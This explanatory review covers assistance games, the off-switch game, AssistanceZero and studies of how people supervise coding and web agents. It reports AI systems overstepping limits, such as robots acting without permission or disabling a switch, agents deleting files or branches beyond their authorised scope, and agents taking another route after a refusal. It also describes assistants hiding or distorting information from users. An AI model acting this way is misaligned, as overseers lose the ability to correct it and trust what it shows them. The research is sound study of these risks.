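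Cooperative games in which each player has private information are extremely hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. In CIRL the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "push left if you want the left cup and right if you want the right one". The hidden state is the world state together with θ, so 100 arm positions and two cups give 200 hidden states.

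The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its current belief about θ. The problem can still be very large, because the coordinator chooses among rules. With five possible pushes, there are 25 rules for the person when there are two cups and almost 10 million when there are ten.

The solution also assumes that the two players agreed on their policies before the person learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a policy. The optimal pair therefore shows the best a perfectly coordinated team could do.

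### Why acting efficiently can teach poorly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

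Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone acting as if alone would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each.

| Person makes | Value | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
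| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 and the team gains about 4. The robot can infer from the less efficient action that the preference is weak, which it could not infer if the person made two staples. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

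But teaching raises the average total over all values of θ only from 69 to about 69.3. Most people in this example have a clear preference, and the efficient action already leads the robot to the right choice. Teaching helps most when the efficient action would mislead the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions in each condition, robots did significantly better after instructive demonstrations. An algorithm produced both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show whether people teach this way.

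The robot learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was fairly rational but not perfect. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour. If it assumed perfection, it couldn't tell many reward functions apart, because they predicted exactly the same path.

### Reading actions as teaching

If people choose actions to inform the robot, the robot should take that purpose into account when interpreting them. Listeners interpret speech this way. Someone who hears that some of the cups are clean usually infers that others are dirty, because the speaker could have said "all". Linguists call this pragmatic inference, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) applied it to CIRL.

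They keep the noisily rational model but change what the person is assumed to care about:

P(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Q is the total reward the team can expect, and it depends on the robot's belief b. An action therefore scores highly if it leads the robot to a belief that makes the robot more helpful, even if the action achieves little by itself. The robot uses this formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

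The definition is circular because the person's choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on how the person chooses. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task and, at each step, look for a choice rule for the person and an interpretation by the robot that are consistent with each other.

In one example, set in a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and toast, but only the salad needs spinach. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that interprets actions literally assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it never infers that they want soup. Given the same actions, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

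With four recipes, the team's probability of cooking the right one was:

| Person's rationality | Literal robot, person not teaching | Pragmatic robot, person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These results are calculated, and no people took part. The two columns differ in the robot and the person, so they do not show how much each contributes. They also leave out the case of a pragmatic robot working with a person who isn't trying to teach, which is likely to be common in practice.

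In that case the robot infers too much from what the person does. In the paperclip example, a robot that expects teaching will infer from two staples that θ is below 0.446, because someone with a weaker preference would have made one of each. If the person's θ is 0.49 and they were just making what they liked best, the robot has given the true value a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise.

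This can do damage in the kitchen. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to the person wanting soup. It expects a person who wants soup to wait with probability 0.8, and one who wants salad to wait with probability 0.1. When the person waits, the robot raises its probability for soup to 0.77 and purées the tomatoes. But if the person waited because the phone rang, the pause is not evidence about the recipe, and the probability should have stayed at 0.3.

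The robot could allow for both possibilities as one way to correct this. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the person is distracted, and that distracted people wait half the time regardless of what they want, its belief rises only to 0.48. The scouts in Yuan and colleagues' browser game assumed that the commander was trying to teach them, but they could have hedged in the same way.

Two partners can misunderstand each other even when both want to cooperate. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours and swapping them work equally well, as long as both partners follow the same convention. People usually match the colours because that is the obvious choice, and a robot has to do the same.

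Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person knows the robot's current belief. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues instead model a person who estimates that belief from the robot's past actions. The estimate consists of many sample beliefs, and those that would have led to the robot's observed actions gain weight. But the robot still assumes that this estimate is correct when it interprets the person's actions. The team also notes that learning fails if the person's choices are too random to distinguish one preference from another.

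### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each position can hold one of ten types of block, counting air. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1 point, whichever player makes it. Some tasks, such as digging the foundations, require little knowledge of the plan, but adding decorations requires a lot.

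Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy according to the rewards it receives. Working with a simulated person, the assistant learned to build almost nothing. They think this is because the reward is so noisy. It depends partly on what the person does, and even a sensible guess about the plan is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the assistant mostly learns that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points, so it stops doing either before it has learned to predict the plan.

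PPO did a little better, building 7.2% of the house, when the assistant was rewarded only for its own actions and received extra encouragement to place the right blocks. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, since it might prevent the person from building in order to earn the points itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network with four outputs:

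- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next;
- a suggested action for the assistant;
- an estimate of the total future reward.

The first two outputs let the program simulate what would happen after each action, and the other two guide the search towards promising actions. If the network gives a 0.7 probability that a position should hold brick, placing a brick there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the probability is only 0.4, the expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait for more evidence. The network learns to predict the plan by comparing its predictions with the actual houses used in training, which give a much clearer signal than the team's score.

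Over 1,000 test episodes with houses that were not in the training data, the results with a simulated person were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well without searching, when it used only the network's suggested action, so its advantage comes from better training rather than extra computation while helping.

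An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated person may not help a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of them. Models trained only to maximise reward built much faster than people and predicted human actions badly. Models that imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise, which combined imitation with planning, completed 91% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. Laidlaw and colleagues used this model to train the final assistant.

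Sixteen people then tried the assistant. After building a house once for practice, each person built it four more times in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

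This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large set of goals, but weaker evidence that they beat other ways of training an assistant. The imitation-trained assistant was first trained on 10,000 simulated episodes of building, then on only nine sessions of an expert helping someone. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because people find it hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left. The participants also had a transparent blueprint of the house in front of them, so the assistant had to infer a fixed plan rather than what people would have liked to build.

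Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a language model could learn to assist in the same way. The actions would be messages, and a hidden task description would replace the house. A second language model would play the user, and a third would judge the result against the description. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and deceiving the simulated user would not improve its score.

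In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. The person observes a hidden state of the world, while the assistant sees only the person's actions. If both follow the paper's algorithms, their average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would have earned. The maximum shortfall from that level shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game. Particular games may be much easier, especially if their goals are as structured as houses.

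### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has an incentive to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to show that a robot can lack this incentive if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

The robot is considering an action, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Being off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is:

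0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 1 = 0.8

If it waits and the person never makes a mistake, the person allows the action only when it is worth +2, so the expected value is:

0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 0 = 1.2

The robot therefore prefers to leave the switch alone. It gains 0.4 by waiting, which is the expected loss that the person prevents. The same argument holds for any other numbers, provided the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad, and the person always chooses correctly. If U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it, the general formula is:

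gain from waiting = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

The argument depends on the person's choice being informative about whether the action is good. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, the robot would gain nothing by waiting for it.

People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

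0.6 · 2 · (1 − e) − 0.4 · 1 · e = 1.2 − 1.6e

This falls to 0.8 when e is 0.25. If the person is wrong more than 25% of the time, the robot does better by acting without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as in the noisily rational model. If β is 1, the person allows the good action with probability 0.88 and the bad one with probability 0.27. Waiting is then worth 0.95, so the robot still defers. If β is 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.73, so the robot acts without waiting.

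### When the robot is too sure

As the robot learns what the person wants, it has less reason to wait for permission. If its belief that the action is good rises from 0.6 to 0.99, acting at once is worth 1.97 and waiting for a person who never errs is worth 1.98. The robot will then act without permission if the person errs even slightly more than 0.5% of the time. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, even if the person never errs.

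A defender of the model can reply that a good assistant should behave this way. If the robot really is right 99% of the time and the person is wrong 5% of the time, most attempts to stop it will be mistakes. This argument holds only if the robot's confidence is justified.

An error in the robot's prior can make it overconfident. Suppose an action is worth 2 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and the person judges wrongly 10% of the time. The action is good with probability 0.6, but the robot's prior says 0.95. The robot calculates that acting is worth 1.85 and waiting for the person's decision is worth 1.705, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 1.04. The person's ability to switch the robot off was meant to protect against such errors, but this error removes the robot's reason to allow it. Errors in the robot's model of the person can have the same effect. Hadfield-Menell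 and colleagues left misspecified priors to future work.

Designers could respond by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. This strengthens its incentive to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A separate switch that the robot cannot disable would avoid the problem, but the game models the case where no such switch exists.

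The game also sets no penalty for asking and lets the robot learn only from the person's decision about the switch. In the example, if the penalty for interrupting a person who makes no mistakes is more than 0.4, the robot will act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot could learn about the person's wishes in some other way, it might disable the switch first, gather the information and then decide for itself.

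### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each side has private information, the two can do better if the robot sometimes acts without permission, even when the person is perfectly rational and the robot shares the person's goals.

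In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
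|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0 the average value is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so the person agrees. The expected value over all four cases is 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. This raises the expected value to 1.75, even though the legacy code sometimes fails.

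Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can defer less to a person who is better informed. In another version of the game with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the best assistant asks only half the time. The expected value rises from 1 to 1.33 because the extra information lets the two divide the decisions better.

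If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, there is always a best solution in which it defers. In the file example, the assistant can say which code it has. The person can then make the right choice in all four cases, which is worth 2, and the assistant can always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that when the assistant can communicate only part of what it has observed, allowing it one more possible message can, in some games, change it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Partial communication is the more realistic case, because an advanced system may know far more than it can explain to a person in the time available.

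In all these examples the person is better off on average when the assistant acts alone. Whether acting alone is a problem depends on how far one trusts the assumption that both sides want the same thing. If the assistant's objective is slightly wrong, acting without permission is much less justified, and the person loses oversight that would have been useful.

### Hiding information to help

Private information can also give a helpful assistant a reason to hide things. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines interference as taking an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects. The paper identifies three reasons why an assistant that shares the person's goals might do this.

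The first reason an assistant might hide information is to pass on what it knows. For example, a person might ask for a list of available versions of a software package when the assistant knows that some of them won't work on this computer. If the assistant can't send a message, its best option is to remove those versions from the list. The person sees fewer versions but chooses one that works. Emmons and colleagues prove that this kind of hiding no longer counts as interference when the assistant's whole policy is considered. A person who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. A person who doesn't know this might wrongly conclude that the missing versions don't exist.

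The second reason depends on human error. One of two settings for a command is better than the other by either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A full manual identifies the better setting and gives the size of the difference. A short summary identifies only the better setting, so the person expects a difference of 4 points. A noisily rational person with β equal to 1 earns 3.93 points on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because they often choose wrongly when they know the difference is only 1. This result depends heavily on the noisily rational model, since a person who always followed the recommendation would do equally well with both.

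The third reason is to find out what the person wants, and it comes closest to deception. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so if the assistant displays them accurately, the person's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, the choice reveals which type of processor they prefer, which helps the assistant choose correctly for them later.

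The assistant could ask instead, and Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is never necessary if both sides can communicate freely. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time and effort, and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

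## Software agents that share a task with a person

A person and a software agent that share a task can exchange messages in plain language, but the person needs time to read each one. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands, and a computer-use agent clicks and types in a browser. For example, a developer might tell a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The developer might then edit the agent's plan, approve a deletion, answer a question, interrupt the agent or later undo what it did. Each of these actions is evidence about what the developer wants, just as a push on a joystick is.

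Arbitration works differently, because a system can't average "delete" and "keep". It has to decide which steps the agent may take alone and which need the person's consent. A wrong deletion may also be permanent, whereas a person can usually steer a drifting robot arm back. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the finished code, so checking the code is not enough.

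### From a plan to an approved action

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. A task goes through these steps:

1. The person types a request. If it is unclear, a lead program called the orchestrator asks a question, then writes a plan in plain language.
2. The person edits the plan and has to accept it before the work starts.
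3. The orchestrator gives each step to a specialised agent and tracks its progress. If the plan fails, it proposes a new one for the person to approve.
4. Before each action, the system checks whether the action might be irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. A click on a button could be either, so a language model decides whether to ask.
5. The person can take over the browser at any time and hand it back.
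6. The person checks the answer, and can look through the actions behind it.

The orchestrator treats the person as another member of the team and can ask them for help once the other agents have failed. It follows a short written description of when to do so. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at this description by trying out the system, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

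The system was tested on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, calculation and reading files. A language model simulated the user. In one condition it was stronger than the model the agents used, and in another it was the same model but had a human-written plan for solving each question.

| Set-up | Correct answers | Tasks where the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
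| Stronger model as user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| User with a solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

Mozannar and colleagues see this as evidence that a little human help greatly improves an agent's performance. But in 18% of tasks, the agent gave no final answer and the simulated user with a solution plan supplied it. Much of the total gain of 21.6 percentage points may therefore have come from the simulated user answering the question instead of guiding the agent.

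Twelve people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. They often edited the agent's plans to add their own preferences. Several thought the agent shouldn't need approval to put an item in a shopping cart, while others wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary, so a single rule about approval would not suit everyone. Some wanted a third option besides yes and no when the agent asked for approval. One participant noticed that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway. Only five of the twelve agreed that they would like to use the system frequently.

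In Magentic-UI, control mostly passes back and forth between the person and the agent. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets both edit a shared workspace and send messages at any time. Real users preferred the best collaborative agents' results to those of fully autonomous agents in 86% of comparisons for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for writing about related research. Communication still failed in 65% of cases with real users.

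Collaboration also made some tasks harder to finish. In simulation, agents using GPT-4o delivered a travel plan within the step limit 74.5% of the time when they worked with a user and 87.3% when they worked alone. The plans they delivered with a user were better on average, but this comparison leaves out the cases where they didn't deliver one in time.

An agent could interrupt at better moments if it learned when people want to step in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) trains models on 400 recordings of people working with a web agent. Training improved the models' accuracy in predicting interventions by 61.4% to 63.4%, and an agent that used these predictions raised user satisfaction by 36.8%. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the moment when a person grabs a robot arm is informative.

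### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the periods from when it starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

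Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from beginners who check each action beforehand to experienced users who let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who refuse an action at the approval prompt have less need to interrupt later, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. They are also unusually heavy users. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day.

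Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. This suggests that the agent has some ability to detect its own uncertainty, though Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

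People interrupt for different reasons, so an interruption is ambiguous feedback. In 32% of cases they supplied missing context or a correction. In 7% they already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. A system that treated every interruption as a sign of error, as RLIF treats takeovers, would misinterpret at least the 14% in these last two groups.

Company data like this can show what large numbers of people do during real work, which a laboratory study cannot. But it covers one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. Anthropic argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Its figures don't test this claim, because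 they measure how often people stepped in but not how many harmful actions those people caught or missed.

Public records allow some independent checks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers. People pushed back in 50% of turns. This figure is much higher than Anthropic's because it includes corrections and reports of failure as well as interruptions. Only 59% of the code that agents produced remained in the versions people saved, so discarded code is a large source of feedback that a count of approvals would miss. These developers may not be typical either, but other researchers can reanalyse their sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines some of them with a second public collection, totalling 20,574 sessions.

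### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop looking closely at what they are approving. The acceptance rate alone does not prove this, because careful users would also accept 93% of prompts if 93% of the proposed actions were good.

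Other evidence points more directly to fatigue. Of the 16 users surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the 105, and the prompt gave too little information in 31, for example by showing a script's name but not what it would do.

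An agent learns less from a person's approval when the person is tired. Suppose the person wants 90% of the actions the agent proposes. If they are attentive, they approve 98% of the actions they want and 10% of those they don't, so an approval raises the probability that they want the action from 0.90 to 0.99. If they are tired, they approve wanted actions at the same rate but also approve 90% of unwanted ones, so an approval raises the probability only to 0.91. An agent that assumed everyone was attentive would become most confident about users who had stopped reading, because those users approve the most actions.

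*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as evidence that someone wants the system to make the same decision for them in future, because they may have been tired or in a hurry when they approved. The same difficulty arises when a person doesn't push a robot arm, except that a click looks like a deliberate choice.

Designers can reduce the number of prompts by asking for approval of a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans also give people more information than a bare command does. But someone who approves "remove unused files" still hasn't seen which files the agent will remove. *Options, Not Clicks* tests an "Always Allow" option that applies only within a specific boundary, such as a particular set of resources, instead of to everything a tool can do. People chose "Always Allow" more often than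 they did with ordinary prompts, but each use granted less, which makes an inattentive click less dangerous.

### Wanting something and authorising it

The developer who asked for a clean-up may well want to delete old branches on the shared server as well as on their own computer. An agent could infer this correctly and still lack permission to delete the branches on the server. Anthropic makes this distinction when it asks whether the user authorised an action, not just whether the action relates to the user's goal. Its internal incident log includes a case in which an agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction.

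As an agent gathers evidence, it can become more confident about what a person wants, but it is still authorised to do only what the person has permitted. In the off-switch game, a sufficiently confident assistant acts without asking, even when a mistaken prior has made it overconfident. A rule requiring authorisation would stop the assistant in that case. It would also stop an assistant that was right, so the person loses some time in exchange for protection against the assistant's errors.

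Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents go beyond what a harmless request allows, for instance by deleting unrelated files. Claude Code never did this when the request stated what the agent was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of cases when the researchers removed that statement and left the task otherwise unchanged. Qu and colleagues conclude that agents match the wording of the statement and don't infer the boundary from the task. The statement may instead have helped by giving the agent useful information, as it would a human assistant. The 17.1% is not an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers selected scenarios that could reveal overeager behaviour.

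The benchmark consists of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that rates were substantially lower in a framework that asks before continuing. Technical permissions alone do not solve the problem, because an agent can respect every permission and still exceed its task (*Let the Agent Do It?*). Agents also look for another route after a refusal. If a developer refused to let an agent delete a branch because the method was risky, another method may be welcome, but if the developer didn't want the branch deleted at all, using another method defeats the refusal.

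In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model sometimes went beyond its authorised scope in tests without checking back (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). The model had also become better at finishing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance persistence against staying in scope (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

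### Training for the whole conversation

An agent that asks good questions needs less guesswork, but standard training can discourage questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly rewards single replies, and a full draft usually looks more helpful than a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by how the conversation turns out. A second language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation several times from that reply. The reply's reward is the average over these continuations of:

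task success − min(λ · length, 1) + judge's score

Length is the amount of text in the conversation, λ sets the penalty for it, and another language model judges qualities such as engagement. Suppose a user wants a warm article about optimism but hasn't mentioned the tone. A rater might give an immediate draft 0.8 and a question about tone 0.4. But conversations that start with the draft might need several rewrites and average 0.5, while those that start with the question average 0.9. The question would then get the higher score under the new reward.

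Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way for document editing, coding and mathematics. Task performance rose by an average of 18.5% in relative terms over the best baseline, the same model instructed to ask questions. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, so the model still failed most problems. Its interactivity score rose much more, as expected, because the training rewarded interactivity. A study in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant provides stronger evidence. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time.

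The method depends on how realistic the simulated user is, as AssistanceZero did in Minecraft. Later work addresses different weaknesses of simulated users:

- *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) removes part of what the simulated user has said before it reaches the agent, to test whether training with a less forthcoming user helps.
- *MIMESIS* (2026) trains the simulator itself, then uses its thoughts and reactions to coach the agent on individual replies.
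- *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulated user evaluate each of the assistant's turns as well as reply to it.
- *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts web agents with new requests at a preset point in the task. This tests whether they can adapt, but not whether they can cope with the moments real people choose.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) objects that most of these methods assume the user starts with a complete goal, which the agent has to uncover. Someone starting an article may not yet know what tone they want, so the agent can't learn it by asking. *DiscoverLLM* therefore builds simulated users who work out what they want during the conversation.

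### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

A coding assistant can also help without asking or guessing what the program is for. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train one to write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. They build on effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens later.

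If a language model can easily predict the next piece of code, the programmer has little influence by typing it. Mathematically, the information that the next piece gives about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about that piece:

I(next piece; future text) ≤ H(next piece)

To make training examples, the method cuts a finished program at a random point and finds the longest continuation that satisfies:

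−log₂ P(continuation) < η

Suppose η is 0.32, so the continuation's total probability has to stay above 0.80. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. The assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Predictability is only a rough guide to importance. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. A continuation that the model assigns high probability may be wrong for a programmer with an unusual design in mind.

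In simulations where another language model acted as the programmer, the method more than doubled the success rate of the strongest baseline for one of the assistants tested. Eighteen people then tried both the method and an untrained assistant with a limit on suggestion length on programming problems. This study used a much looser threshold, η = 4, which lets a continuation's probability fall to about 0.06.

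| | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length, characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more (p = 0.015), but they did not find its suggestions significantly more relevant. People accepted about 17 suggestions each from the empowerment assistant and about 21 from the other, a difference that the acceptance rates don't show. They seem to have preferred an assistant that interrupted less and left them less to clean up, even though it supplied less code.

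None of these measures directly shows whether people kept more control over the important decisions. A fairer test of the objective would compare this assistant with one that makes equally few, equally short suggestions but stops at random points. The experiments also used only competitive programming problems, which have a fixed goal. Someone designing a larger program makes more decisions about what it should do, so stopping at the right points could matter more, but those points may also be harder to predict.

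## Why behaviour does not settle what a person values

A robot arm could watch someone steer a cup around a laptop a hundred times, predict the next detour correctly and still have no information about why the person makes it. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the same behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. People also make mistakes, and behaviour alone can't show whether someone failed to get what they wanted or wanted something else. Every model of human choice that a robot could use is also wrong to some degree.

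### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that even complete knowledge of someone's optimal policy leaves a large set of reward functions that fit it. For rewards that depend only on the state, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition that a fitting reward function has to meet in every state:

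average V(next state) after the chosen action ≥ average V(next state) after any other action

A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the expected total reward of the observed behaviour exceeds that of the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but they present it as a heuristic, and the margin may be narrow under the person's real reward function.

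Suppose a person reaching past a laptop loses 1 point for every second of motion, plus a penalty if the path spends a second above the laptop. The detour around the laptop takes 2 seconds longer than the path over it. If the person is rational and always takes the detour, the penalty must be at least 2 points. It could be 3 or 300, and the robot can't tell which by observing the same reach again. If somebody moves the laptop so that the detour takes 5 seconds longer than the path over it, and the person now reaches over it, the penalty must be between 2 and 5.

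*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats all feedback as inequalities like these. It shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. In a small example with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible reward functions most, because each one implies that the chosen path beats every alternative, while a comparison, a correction or an emergency stop gives only one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, since they can also rank paths that nobody would choose to demonstrate.

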